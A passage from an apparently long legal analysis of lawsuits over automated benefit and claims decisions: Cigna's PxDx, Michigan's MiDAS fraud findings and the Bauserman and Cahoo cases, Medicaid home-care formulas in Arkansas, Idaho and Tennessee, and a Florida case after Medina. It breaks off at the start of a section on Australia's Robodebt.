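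Members would bear part of that cost. In a self-funded plan, the money for a needless test comes out of the same budget as everyone's wages and premiums. Muney defended PxDx on similar grounds, saying that the company designed it to prevent care it considered unneeded or even harmful. If the company paid doctors to read 300,000 files about cheap tests, it would also have to charge somebody for their time.

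This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules but a weaker one for having almost no damages, because Congress could have written a single national rule that compensated injured patients. The judges in *Corcoran* observed that reviewing treatment in advance had become widespread since 1974, and that shielding reviewers from liability removes a check on poor decisions. Patients can sue a doctor for malpractice for sending them home too early, but they usually can't sue a reviewer whose refusal to pay has the same result.

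Some evidence on the cost comes from state and local governments' health plans. ERISA does not cover these plans, so their members can often sue under state law, and those governments still offer coverage. But this is weak evidence about private employers, because a government competing for teachers is in a different position from a restaurant chain deciding whether to offer insurance.

### Two plaintiffs and 2.1 million pages

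By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026). That filing names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs, and no longer includes Abbas, the only one of the original six who had a recent PxDx denial and had appealed.

The two sides asked Drozd to let the plaintiffs file for class certification by October 29, 2026, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. The existing schedule sets a trial for November 30, 2027.

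Class certification will be difficult. In an earlier ERISA suit over the price of medical equipment, Cigna persuaded a judge not to certify a class, on the ground that each employer's plan needed its own assessment (Becker's, *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment*). The wording of the PxDx plans also varies. According to Cigna's motion, five of the six original plaintiffs' employers used the sentence about procedures that vary by service, while Abbas's employer listed factors for deciding necessity. Members' deadlines would also have passed on different dates.

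Kessel's statement may now help the plaintiffs, though. Judges often ask how class members can be identified, and Cigna has sworn that it sends a separate letter every time PxDx produces a denial. If so, its own files contain a list of the members.

Other PxDx lawsuits are in Connecticut, where Cigna has its headquarters. A member filed one there in late August 2023, a month after the California case, according to Healthcare Dive. A larger one, *Snyder v. Cigna*, followed in November, and in March 2024 Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the plaintiffs had relied on a misleading article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). *Snyder* was still active in August 2026. The lawyers in the two cases are using the same search terms and document custodians, and they have agreed to question each Cigna witness only once for both.

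Those records could show whether Cigna ever used PxDx without sending the letter, the question on which Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow lost. Drozd based his finding on "the evidence now before" the court, and until final judgment, a federal judge can revise a ruling that ends the case for only some of the plaintiffs.

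## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: deadlines, immunity and nine years to a settlement

Nobody doubted that software had made the decisions in Michigan, whereas Cigna's members had to prove that it had handled their claims. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decide that people had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency then took money from their wages and tax refunds. Two groups sued, one in state court and the other in federal court. The parties in the state case, *Bauserman*, spent the first seven years litigating a filing deadline and whether Michigan could owe anyone damages. The main obstacle in the federal case, *Cahoo*, was the officials' qualified immunity.

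### How the program found fraud

The agency began developing MiDAS with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible without staff, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS compared claimants' records with data from employers and government agencies. When something did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and then applied a logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to respond. Fraud depends on intent, which a multiple-choice form is unlikely to reveal.

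Many of the mismatches probably arose even though the claimant had reported correctly. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in January, loses his job, and claims benefits for February and March, correctly reporting no income for those weeks. His employer reports only his total for the quarter. If the agency spreads the $6,500 evenly over 13 weeks, he seems to have hidden $500 in every week he claimed. Judges called this practice income spreading. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an earlier appeal in the federal case, MiDAS automatically found fraud if a person reported no income for any week of a quarter in which he had earned income.

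MiDAS sent many questionnaires only to claimants' online accounts, which people tend to stop checking once they are back at work. After it issued a fraud determination, claimants had 30 days to protest before the debt became final, and most found out too late, according to Justia. Phoning did not help much. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the Eastern District of Michigan, the head of one collection unit testified that her staff told callers with questions about the fraud finding to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

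The debts were large because Michigan law then set the penalty for fraud at up to four times the overpayment. Grant Bauserman, who had lost his job at the manufacturer Eaton Aeroquip, received a demand for $19,910. That is exactly five times $3,982, the total for eleven weeks at the state's maximum weekly benefit of $362, so about $16,000 of his debt was probably penalty.

The state later reviewed about 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent, or roughly 20,500, did not involve fraud. Justia credits the review to Michigan's Auditor General, but the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) credits the agency. The figure is much better evidence than the 90 percent reversal rate in the UnitedHealth case, because the review was not limited to people who had appealed. It still does not mean that 93 percent of these people owed nothing.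 Someone who misunderstood a form and received $300 too much had not committed fraud but might have had to repay the money. The court also cited a press estimate that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015.

### Six months to notify the state

In October 2014 the agency asked Bauserman and his former employer, Eaton, about earnings he might have hidden. Both answered that he had not worked there while collecting benefits. Eaton later explained that it had made one payment in 2014 for work he did in 2013. The agency sent the fraud notices anyway on December 3, and he appealed online the next day. An administrative hearing office sent his appeal back to the agency. On June 16, 2015, the agency took his state and federal tax refunds.

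He sued on September 9. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it eventually returned his money. He continued the lawsuit on behalf of everyone in his position, and Teddy Broe and Karl Williams joined him in October.

Michigan allows people to sue the state only on conditions that its legislature sets. One is that they file the claim, or a notice that they intend to, with the Court of Claims, which hears money claims against the state. The deadline was one year in general and six months for "property damage or personal injuries". Governmental immunity bars claims that miss it. The reasons legislatures usually give for such rules, that the state needs to investigate while the evidence is fresh and to plan for the cost, are not very persuasive here because the agency already held the records and was producing the debts itself.

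Both sides accepted the six-month limit but disagreed about when it started to run. The Court of Claims counted from the date the agency cleared the men. In 2017 the Court of Appeals counted from the original fraud notices, reasoning that the harm was the lack of a fair procedure and the later seizures only resulted from it. On that view, Bauserman's deadline passed on June 3, 2015, 13 days before the agency took anything from him.

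In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously held that the deadline ran from the date the state first took each man's property. The court reasoned that the constitution forbids taking property without due process, so nothing unlawful happens until the state takes some. Before then, the agency could still have offered a proper hearing or dropped the matter.

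| Plaintiff | Fraud notice | First seizure | Joined the lawsuit | In time, counting from the notice? | In time, counting from the seizure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | December 3, 2014 | June 16, 2015 | September 9, 2015 | No | Yes |
| Teddy Broe | July 15, 2014 | May 2015 | October 19, 2015 | No | Yes |
| Karl Williams | June 22, 2012 | May 16, 2014 | October 19, 2015 | No | No |

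Williams lost his claim although the agency was still collecting from him. The notice period ran from when it first garnished his wages, and its later seizure of a tax refund did not restart that period. His fraud notice also predated MiDAS, so his claim would have revealed less about the software. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack doubted that a strict notice deadline should apply to constitutional claims, but Williams had conceded that it did.

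The 2019 ruling helps people who never saw a notice, because they are likely to notice losing a tax refund. It helps less when someone notices the loss but takes a year to find out the reason. *House Bill No. 4442*, introduced in the Michigan Legislature in 2021, proposed that the filing period for people accused between 2007 and 2016 start only when they received actual notice of the accusation, not counting electronic notice.

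For now, deliberate concealment by the state can stop the notice deadline from running. In *McCormick v Michigan State University* (2026), a dispute over two law professors' contracts, the Michigan Supreme Court left in place a lower-court ruling to that effect. Justice Brian Zahra dissented, arguing that the notice statute contains no such exception. Even if the exception survives, Michigan courts require an affirmative, fraudulent act, and a vague letter that doesn't mention software probably would not qualify.

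### Whether Michigan can owe damages

The agency also argued that the Michigan constitution gives nobody a right to damages. Bauserman could not easily sue the agency any other way. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that a state is not a "person" that can be sued under Section 1983, and the Eleventh Amendment barred him from suing the state for money in federal court.

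In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for him, four to three. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a right without a remedy is only a hope. Michigan courts can therefore award damages when the state violates its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, as Michigan's equal protection clause does, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy.

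The agency argued that unemployment appeals were an adequate remedy. Cavanagh disagreed, because administrative judges cannot decide constitutional questions or compensate people for the consequences of a seizure. A refund does little for someone who went bankrupt while the state had the money. For some class members, the time to appeal had also run out before they knew they had grounds to sue.

Justice Elizabeth Welch cast the fourth vote but was more cautious. She expected the usual remedy for an unfair procedure to be a fair procedure, and would allow damages only for violations of the constitution's Declaration of Rights. She thought this case was different because the men alleged a system-wide failure that had cost them more than the agency gave back.

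Justice David Viviano, in a dissent that Zahra joined, argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages. A month earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Egbert v. Boule* that federal courts should almost never infer such a right from the federal Constitution. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) emphasizes the contrast between that ruling and the Michigan majority's. Viviano also thought the majority's test had no clear limits. He asked who could claim damages if the state mismanaged its fish and game trust fund, one of the minor matters that Michigan's constitution regulates. He added that damages may do little to deter officials, who do not pay them.

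Viviano's most specific argument came from *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988). The government had wrongly cut off disability benefits and later restored them, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused damages for the hardship in between because Congress had provided an elaborate appeals process. Michigan's unemployment appeals go through the agency, an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the courts. Viviano pointed out that Bauserman and Broe had chosen to receive notices online, had used the appeals process and had gotten their money back.

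This is a fair description of the process on paper, but Bauserman appealed within a day and the agency took his refunds six months later without having resolved the appeal. Viviano wrote that the agency corrected its errors "within just a few months" of the men's challenges, but Bauserman waited almost ten months, and the correction came only after he sued. Justice Elizabeth Clement dissented on the narrower ground that nobody had asked the court to replace its older test, and she agreed with Viviano that the men would lose under that test.

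The majority sent the case back to the Court of Claims for the men to prove their allegations.

### What the settlement was worth

The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and the Court of Claims approved it in early 2024, the ninth year of the lawsuit.

Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) reported that the class could include as many as 40,000 people. The $20 million settlement would come to $500 each for that many people, or about $980 for each of the roughly 20,500 findings that the state's review rejected. Lawyers' fees come out of the total first, and if they were a third of it, those amounts would fall to about $333 and $650.

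The number of people who could claim was presumably much smaller, since the 2019 deadline ruling excluded anyone whose property the state had not seized, or had seized too early. This increased the share of those who remained. If 5,000 people qualified, each would get $4,000 before fees. The payments came on top of any refunds the agency had already made, so they compensated people for months or years without the money.

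### Nineteen officials and three contractors

The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued in federal court in 2017, using Section 1983 against 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors.

In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit dismissed the plaintiffs' equal protection claim and gave the officials immunity from the Fourth Amendment claim, but it let the due process claim continue. The judges considered the due process right clearly established, which defeats qualified immunity, even though no earlier case concerned a program like MiDAS. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments. That requirement still applies when a computer cuts them off, although the officials' lawyers had in effect argued that the new technology exempted them.

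Four years later the same court, with two different judges in the majority, gave immunity to the last two officials, Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency, and Stephen Geskey, who had headed its policy unit. Between the rulings, Judge David Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan had refused to certify a class and dismissed most of the defendants. Four plaintiffs remained.

The evidence had also changed the claim by showing that MiDAS accused all four after their benefits ended, so it had not interrupted anyone's payments. The agency took their property months or years later, after sending notices and allowing 30 days to protest. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that *Goldberg* did not cover these facts and that no other case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate, but he did not decide whether they were.

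The Michigan Supreme Court had held in *Bauserman* that the violation happens when the state takes the property, which made Bauserman's lawsuit timely. In *Cahoo* the same reasoning helped the officials, because it meant the agency had sent its notices before the violation and could cite them as a warning. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting, thought the injury occurred when MiDAS issued the fraud finding. Her view would have let the *Cahoo* plaintiffs go to trial, but a court applying it to Michigan's notice deadline would have dismissed Bauserman's suit.

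The plaintiffs also had difficulty finding someone to hold responsible. Section 1983 makes officials liable only for what they did themselves, so the plaintiffs had to connect each defect to a person. According to the Eastern District of Michigan, one team drafted the forms and the legal department reviewed them before they went to Geskey and the director. Geskey testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees. Moffett-Massey took over when MiDAS was already running. Clay Tierney, who had led the project, was no longer a defendant. Nobody had produced evidence linking the two remaining officials to the way the agency delivered its notices, so Sutton would not consider that defect.

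Batchelder wrote that the pair "appear to argue their incompetence as an excuse" and that a jury could find they had knowingly broken the law.

Suzette Heathcote tried to revive the class by asking to join a month after Lawson refused certification and nearly four years after the suit began. Her lawyer admitted that he had been content to let others pursue the case. The Sixth Circuit held that she was too late to join, even though the pending class action had paused the deadline for filing her own suit.

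The Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling ended the case against the officials, but claims were still pending against two contractors, FAST Enterprises, which had helped build MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, which had managed the project. The contractors had argued that they had caused no harm and that, as private companies, they could not violate anyone's constitutional rights. Lawson had refused to end the case before trial on either ground.

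### What the judges concluded about MiDAS

The clearest finding against the program came from the U.S. Department of Labor. In September 2015 a department official wrote to Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make a fraud determination, and that the state agency must first investigate fully and hear the claimant. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department's formal report in November concluded that the practice violated federal regulations. By then the state agency had turned off automatic fraud findings because its own staff had noticed how many the system was producing.

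Judge Lawson held that the questionnaires did not adequately tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud, but he left it to a jury to decide what difference that had made. Judge Sutton agreed that the program was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and that software should not make findings about a person's intent. He also criticized income spreading and the penalties. These criticisms did not affect the result, and he wrote that the court would have ruled the same way if staff had made every decision by hand.

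Neither case produced a judgment on whether a state may constitutionally let a program find someone guilty of fraud. The 93 percent figure appears as background in a footnote of the 2022 *Bauserman* opinion, because a due process claim depends on whether people had notice and a hearing, not on how often the program was wrong. The high error rate probably made a settlement more attractive to the state, but a trial might have made the state explain why its software was so inaccurate.

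### When the appeals process is the complaint

Bauserman sued before finishing his unemployment appeals, and the agency objected. The Court of Claims excused him because he was challenging the agency's procedures as a whole, and the agency did not contest that point on appeal. Alabama's courts did not excuse the unemployed workers in *Williams v. Reed*, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived their suit in 2025.

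The Alabama case did not involve software. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rejects Alabama’s Attempt to Use Administrative Delay to Immunize Itself* explains that Alabama law requires the labor department to decide claims "promptly" but bars claimants from suing until the department has decided their appeals. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, called this a "catch-22" for workers complaining of delay.

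Kavanaugh relied on earlier cases in which the Court had stopped states from using their own procedural rules to shield officials from Section 1983 suits. In one of them, *Felder v. Casey* (1988), the Court held that a Wisconsin notice deadline much like Michigan's could not bar a Section 1983 suit in state court. That holding would not have helped Williams, the Michigan plaintiff who missed the six-month limit, because he was suing the agency itself under the state constitution.

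Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that states may decide for themselves which federal claims their courts will hear. No other justice joined that part of his opinion. Three joined the second part, where he argued that Alabama's rule was lawful even under the Court's precedents because it applied equally to state and federal claims. That is a serious point, since Alabama had not singled out civil rights suits, but a rule that treats everyone alike can still make one kind of claim impossible to bring, as this one did. RumbergerKirk's *Supreme Court Sides with Alabama Plaintiffs Caught in "Catch-22"* notes the dissent's concern about "ripple effects" on other state rules, which the decision left unresolved.

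Because the ruling covers only complaints about delay, it might not help a person who received a prompt but wrong fraud finding and missed the 30-day deadline to protest. The ruling also depends on Section 1983, which overrides state law, but the UnitedHealth patients, who made a similar futility argument, faced an appeals requirement written by Congress. Section 1983 also covers only rights that federal law gives to individuals, a limit that has become important in Medicaid cases.

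The Alabama workers had asked for an order making the department process their claims faster. Even if they win, the department could still deny those claims.

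## Medicaid home-care formulas: suits that reached a ruling

Michigan's unemployed workers mostly wanted money for past harm, but Medicaid recipients have more often asked judges to change how a state makes decisions. Medicaid is a health program for poor and disabled people that the federal government and the states fund together. It also pays for help at home, and some states use software formulas to set how much help each person gets. Recipients sued over these formulas in Arkansas and Idaho, and in Tennessee they sued over software that decides who qualifies for Medicaid. They won in all three states, and the judges in Idaho and Tennessee examined the software itself.

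### How answers become hours

An assessor visits the person and fills in a questionnaire about what she can do alone, and the software converts the answers into an amount of care. Arkansas used a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups with similar needs. In an invented version of such a system, an assessor scores four tasks from 0 (no help) to 4 (complete help). The state gives 40 hours a week to anyone who scores 11 or more and 28 hours to anyone who scores between 7 and 10. Ruth, who is partly paralyzed, has learned to eat a sandwich by herself:

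| Task | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in bed | 3 | 3 |
| Getting to the toilet | 3 | 3 |
| Using the toilet | 3 | 3 |
| Eating | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |
| Hours a week | 40 | 28 |

One recipient loses 12 hours of help a week when her score drops by one point, while a neighbor whose score falls from 14 to 13 loses none.

Idaho's software sets a yearly budget for each person instead of sorting people into groups. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explained the calculation with one plaintiff's figures. The software started from a fixed $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before the adjustments for her other answers. Assessors copied scores by hand from a 20-page booklet, and the judge found that a few points could still change a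 budget by thousands of dollars.

States have decent reasons to want a formula. Two nurses may assign similar patients quite different hours of care, and a legislature needs to estimate what the program will cost.

### Arkansas: a formula without proper public notice

Nurses set home-care hours in Arkansas until the state switched to an algorithm in 2016. People with severe physical disabilities sued in state court, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Arkansas law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. The plaintiffs argued that the Department of Human Services had not properly told the public about the change, so they did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate. The trial court thought they would probably win and issued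 a temporary restraining order, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld in November 2017.

*Ledgerwood* was therefore a ruling about who was likely to win. On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen issued the final ruling on public notice, barring the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. About 8,800 people were in the program, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The department then adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, but in 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed him, five to two, finding that the emergency rule complied with his order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

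Plaintiffs can bring a rulemaking claim like this without understanding the formula, and a win covers everyone the formula affects. But an agency can fix the violation by publishing the same formula properly. The claim also works only against government, since no law requires UnitedHealth to invite public comment before it adopts a program like nH Predict.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients, also sued in federal court in 2016, arguing that the state's letters did not explain why people's hours had fallen. Litigation in Idaho tested that kind of due process claim in far more detail.

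### Idaho: a budget formula built on 733 records

In 2011 Idaho sent letters cutting the budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. Some budgets fell by as much as 42 percent. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, the state's health department called its methods for calculating budgets "secrets". One of the plaintiffs, K.W., was a 30-year-old man whom assessors had given a functional age of 15 months.

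The federal court restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their earlier levels while the case continued, and later extended this protection to all of the program's roughly 3,600 participants. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the letters were inadequate because they did not say why budgets had fallen. The state eventually agreed in a partial settlement to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting methods.

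Judge B. Lynn Winmill considered the quality of Idaho's formula in March 2016. The state had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had ID numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. Winmill put the loss at 66 percent, apparently leaving out the 1,300 records discarded first. The loss from the original 3,512 records was 79 percent.

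Idaho replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. A random sample of that size would be quite good for a program this small, but the records were not lost at random. The state's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he blamed on a change in record-keeping there.

State officials also estimated that the formula gave between 10 and 15 percent of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people. Idaho had never checked how many people actually received inadequate budgets, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, although it knew it should. An official testified that lawyers had advised the state to stop testing during the lawsuit. Earlier, when employees reconsidered the software's figure, they raised 62 percent of the budgets, but Idaho had abolished that step. (Like the reversal rate in the UnitedHealth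 case, the 62 percent covers only people who asked, so it probably overstates the error rate.)

The remaining appeals were a poor substitute. An official could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", a phrase the state had not defined, and the state gave no reasons to participants who lost. The state barred the assessor's scoring booklet from hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Participants could look at specific questions in it but could not show a hearing officer the assessor's mistakes.

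Winmill applied the due process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same 1976 decision that Judge Tunheim used to excuse unfinished Medicare appeals. Under that test, a court weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. He ruled that both the appeals and the formula violated due process. He found that the formula was unreliable and therefore took away people's benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to produce plans to fix and regularly test the formula, define "health and safety", let people use the booklet in appeals, and find each participant a competent helper.

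This went much further than ordering a clearer letter, though Winmill left repairing the formula largely to the two sides because their experts disagreed about how to do it. He also rejected the claim that the budget limits discriminated on their face against people with developmental disabilities. He thought a trial was needed to decide whether cuts would push particular plaintiffs into institutions.

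In 2016 the court approved a settlement that requires Idaho to develop a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to put a fair one in place, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who oversees compliance, to speed up the process.

### Tennessee: who qualifies at all

Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it began using TEDS, an eligibility system that Deloitte built and that can decide cases without a human. Carlissa Caudill had severe lung disease and received Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit that qualifies people for TennCare automatically. TEDS did not reliably load information about that benefit. TennCare told her she was not in any group it covered, and she went two months without coverage, avoiding care her doctor had ordered. In an identity mix-up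 much like Nora Blake's, the state merged DiJuana Davis's family with another that had the same case number in the old system and mailed her letters to the wrong address. When she did not reply, the state ended coverage for her and her five children, and she missed a surgery.

Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held a five-day trial in the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith* in November 2023. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), issued on August 26, he found that defects in TEDS had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category a person might qualify under. He held that this violated the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) because the neglected categories covered disabled people. The state argued that TEDS was designed to check every category and that the failures came from bad data, employees' mistakes and other defects. Crenshaw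 answered that these were all TennCare's mistakes.

He also found due process violations. TennCare had sent more than 179,000 people letters that cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the rule that disqualified them. It also refused some people hearings unless they first raised what it considered a valid factual dispute. Between March 2019 and October 2022 it received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals, and resolved 84 percent of them in the person's favor without a hearing. That suggests many terminations were needless, but TEDS may not have caused them all, since some people may have sent missing documents only when they appealed. Another 5,767 appeals ended without a hearing, a favorable decision or a withdrawal.

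The class covered everyone who had lost TennCare since March 2019 or would lose it later, except people who asked to leave. Caudill's eligibility depends on facts about her, but the answer to whether a letter must cite a specific rule is the same for everyone who received one. Crenshaw therefore certified 15 common questions, and the class won at least partly on nine of them.

TennCare (2024) argued after the trial that the plaintiffs had not tied their claims to evidence that any individual was harmed, and that they wanted a "destructive advisory opinion", a ruling on the law without a real dispute behind it. This is close to a standing argument. It has some force because Caudill, Davis and most of the others regained coverage, and a past loss does not by itself justify an order about the future. But most TennCare members must requalify every year through the same system, so another wrong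 termination is plausible. Crenshaw also pointed to witnesses who could have used one set of information that TennCare left out of its letters.

The ruling decided only that the state was liable. In a September 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024) clarified that the ruling was not a final judgment and that the time to appeal would not start while the parties were in mediation.

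### Why these suits got through

Unlike the Medicare patients suing UnitedHealth, Caudill did not need a judge to excuse unfinished appeals. Medicaid recipients can sue under Section 1983, and under *Patsy v. Florida Board of Regents* they don't have to go through the state's appeals first. Georgia Patsy, an employee of a state university, alleged that it had denied her jobs because of her race and sex. The Supreme Court let her go straight to federal court. It reasoned that Congress had passed the statute in 1871 partly because it did not trust the states to protect federal rights. It also reasoned that Congress would not have needed to write a limited rule in 1980 requiring prisoners to exhaust administrative remedies if everyone already had to do so. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but thought a general exhaustion rule would be better policy.

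The warning in *Williams v. Reed* about skipping a procedure and then calling it unfair mattered less here, because the plaintiffs challenged the letters and appeals themselves, and many had appealed.

Preemption removed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but it was not an issue in the home-care suits because their main claims were federal. Timing also helped the Medicaid recipients, who were losing benefits they still received. The Michigan plaintiffs in *Cahoo* could not rely on *Goldberg v. Kelly* because their benefits had already ended.

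They also asked for orders instead of damages, so neither sovereign nor qualified immunity barred their claims. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, they did not have to show which official had designed which defect. A class that seeks only an order also does not have to show that common questions outweigh individual ones. But such an order does not compensate Caudill for two months of untreated illness, although TennCare did restore her coverage retroactively.

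A suit without damages offers lawyers no share of a payout, so nonprofits brought most of these cases. *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024) reports that the Tennessee Justice Center, the National Health Law Program and the National Center for Law and Economic Justice worked with a private firm that volunteered its time. Winning plaintiffs in Section 1983 cases can also recover legal fees, and Winmill awarded $400,234.26 for about four years of work in Idaho. Legal-aid lawyers handle individual cases, so they are well placed to notice when one error affects many people. In September 2019, the state closed the appeal of Johnny Walker, another TennCare member, on the grounds that it was late. The Tennessee Justice Center wrote to the state about him on October 10, and the state admitted its mistake the next day.

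### What *Medina* took away

Section 1983 covers rights under federal statutes as well as the Constitution, and many Medicaid suits relied on both. On June 26, 2025, the Supreme Court made the statutory claims much harder to bring in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*. South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid program, and the organization and a patient, Julie Edwards, sued. The Medicaid Act requires states to let patients use any qualified provider. The justices held, six to three, that this provision does not clearly give individuals a right they can enforce under Section 1983, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) summarizes.

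Two years earlier, in *Talevski*, the Court had let a nursing home resident's family sue under another federal law. According to KFF's *SCOTUS Ruling on Medina v. Planned Parenthood Will Limit Access to Care*, the majority distinguished the two cases because the nursing home law explicitly refers to residents' rights. Most of the Medicaid Act instead lists what a state's plan must include for the state to receive federal money.

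The majority treated such conditions somewhat like a contract. A state that accepts the money should know clearly whether it has also agreed to private lawsuits, and the normal response to a breach is for federal officials to withhold funds. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, an analysis for an anti-abortion group, McDonnell and Mendelson (2025) welcomed the result as respecting the states' authority. But withholding funds would hurt the people the condition protects. If federal officials had cut off TennCare's money over TEDS, Caudill might have lost her coverage again.

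Vasser (2026) argues that *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* effectively overturned *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), which allowed Section 1983 suits over federal statutes, and undermines the Medicaid Act's requirement that states provide help with reasonable promptness. That may go too far, since *Talevski* remains good law. But most Medicaid provisions, including the one that requires states to offer a fair hearing, lack the wording that the *Medina* majority wants.

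| Claim | Case | Legal basis | After *Medina* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of provider | *Medina* | Medicaid Act | Individuals cannot sue under Section 1983 |
| Reasonable promptness | Various | Medicaid Act | In serious doubt |
| Fair hearing and proper notice | *A.M.C.* | Medicaid Act | In serious doubt |
| Unexplained cuts, inadequate appeals | *K.W.*, *A.M.C.* | Due Process Clause | Survives |
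| Unreliable formula | *K.W.* | Due Process Clause | Survives |
| Disability discrimination | *A.M.C.* | ADA, which people can enforce directly | Survives |
| No public notice of a new formula | *Ledgerwood* | State law | Survives |

In *A.M.C.*, Crenshaw relied on earlier Sixth Circuit decisions that let people enforce the fair-hearing provision, and the state can now ask him to reconsider because his ruling is not final. But the ruling is less vulnerable to challenge than that suggests, because every violation he found under the Medicaid Act was also a due process violation, and the ADA finding stands separately.

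The larger loss is for people who say that a state gives them too little care, because due process governs only how a state decides and explains a cut. If a state measured a person's needs accurately, explained the result and heard her appeal, she would need some other law to argue that 28 hours a week is not enough.

### A Florida case after *Medina*

Florida Medicaid recipients went to trial in the summer of 2024 over letters ending their coverage, with claims under both the Medicaid Act and due process. They were still waiting for a verdict when the Supreme Court decided *Medina*, and the state notified the judge of the decision that day. In July 2025 the plaintiffs filed a new complaint without the Medicaid Act claims, according to the filings listed in Affordable Care Act Litigation's *6008 Amendments*.

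The due process claim was enough to win a ruling on January 6, 2026, when Judge Marcia Morales Howard wrote in a 273-page decision that the letters "border on the incomprehensible" (quoted in Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, *Case Explainer*, 2026). Florida had argued that the letters need not give individual facts or explain the law, because the public is presumed to know the law and recipients can call the state for more information (Florida Health Justice Project, *FHJP Court Victory*, 2026). Howard ordered the state to include more about how it calculates income and what the eligibility limits are (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate*, 2026).

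Florida appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed on November 4, 2026, according to *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, a National Health Law Program page by lawyers for the class. Before Florida ends a class member's Medicaid because of income, it must now send a letter explaining whose coverage will end and why, roughly what Nora Blake's lawyer asked for.

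## Australia's Robodebt: tribunal losses that changed nothing

Tennessee and Florida defended their Medicaid letters at trial, so a judge had to rule on them. Australia's federal government ran an automated debt-collection scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 and never defended its legal basis at a trial. Members of a review tribunal repeatedly rejected the method, but hardly anyone outside the government could read their decisions, and the department did not appeal them.

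Robodebt was meant to recover excess welfare payments. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment, put the unlawful claims at a minimum of A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them and later promised to refund it.

### How averaging invents a debt

Many Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took wage totals from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period they covered, and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings people had reported.

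Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules are more complicated.) Leo does casual warehouse work over eight weeks and reports every dollar correctly. The tax office has only the total, $2,800:

| Fortnight | Earned and reported | Correct benefit | Averaged earnings | Benefit on the average | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
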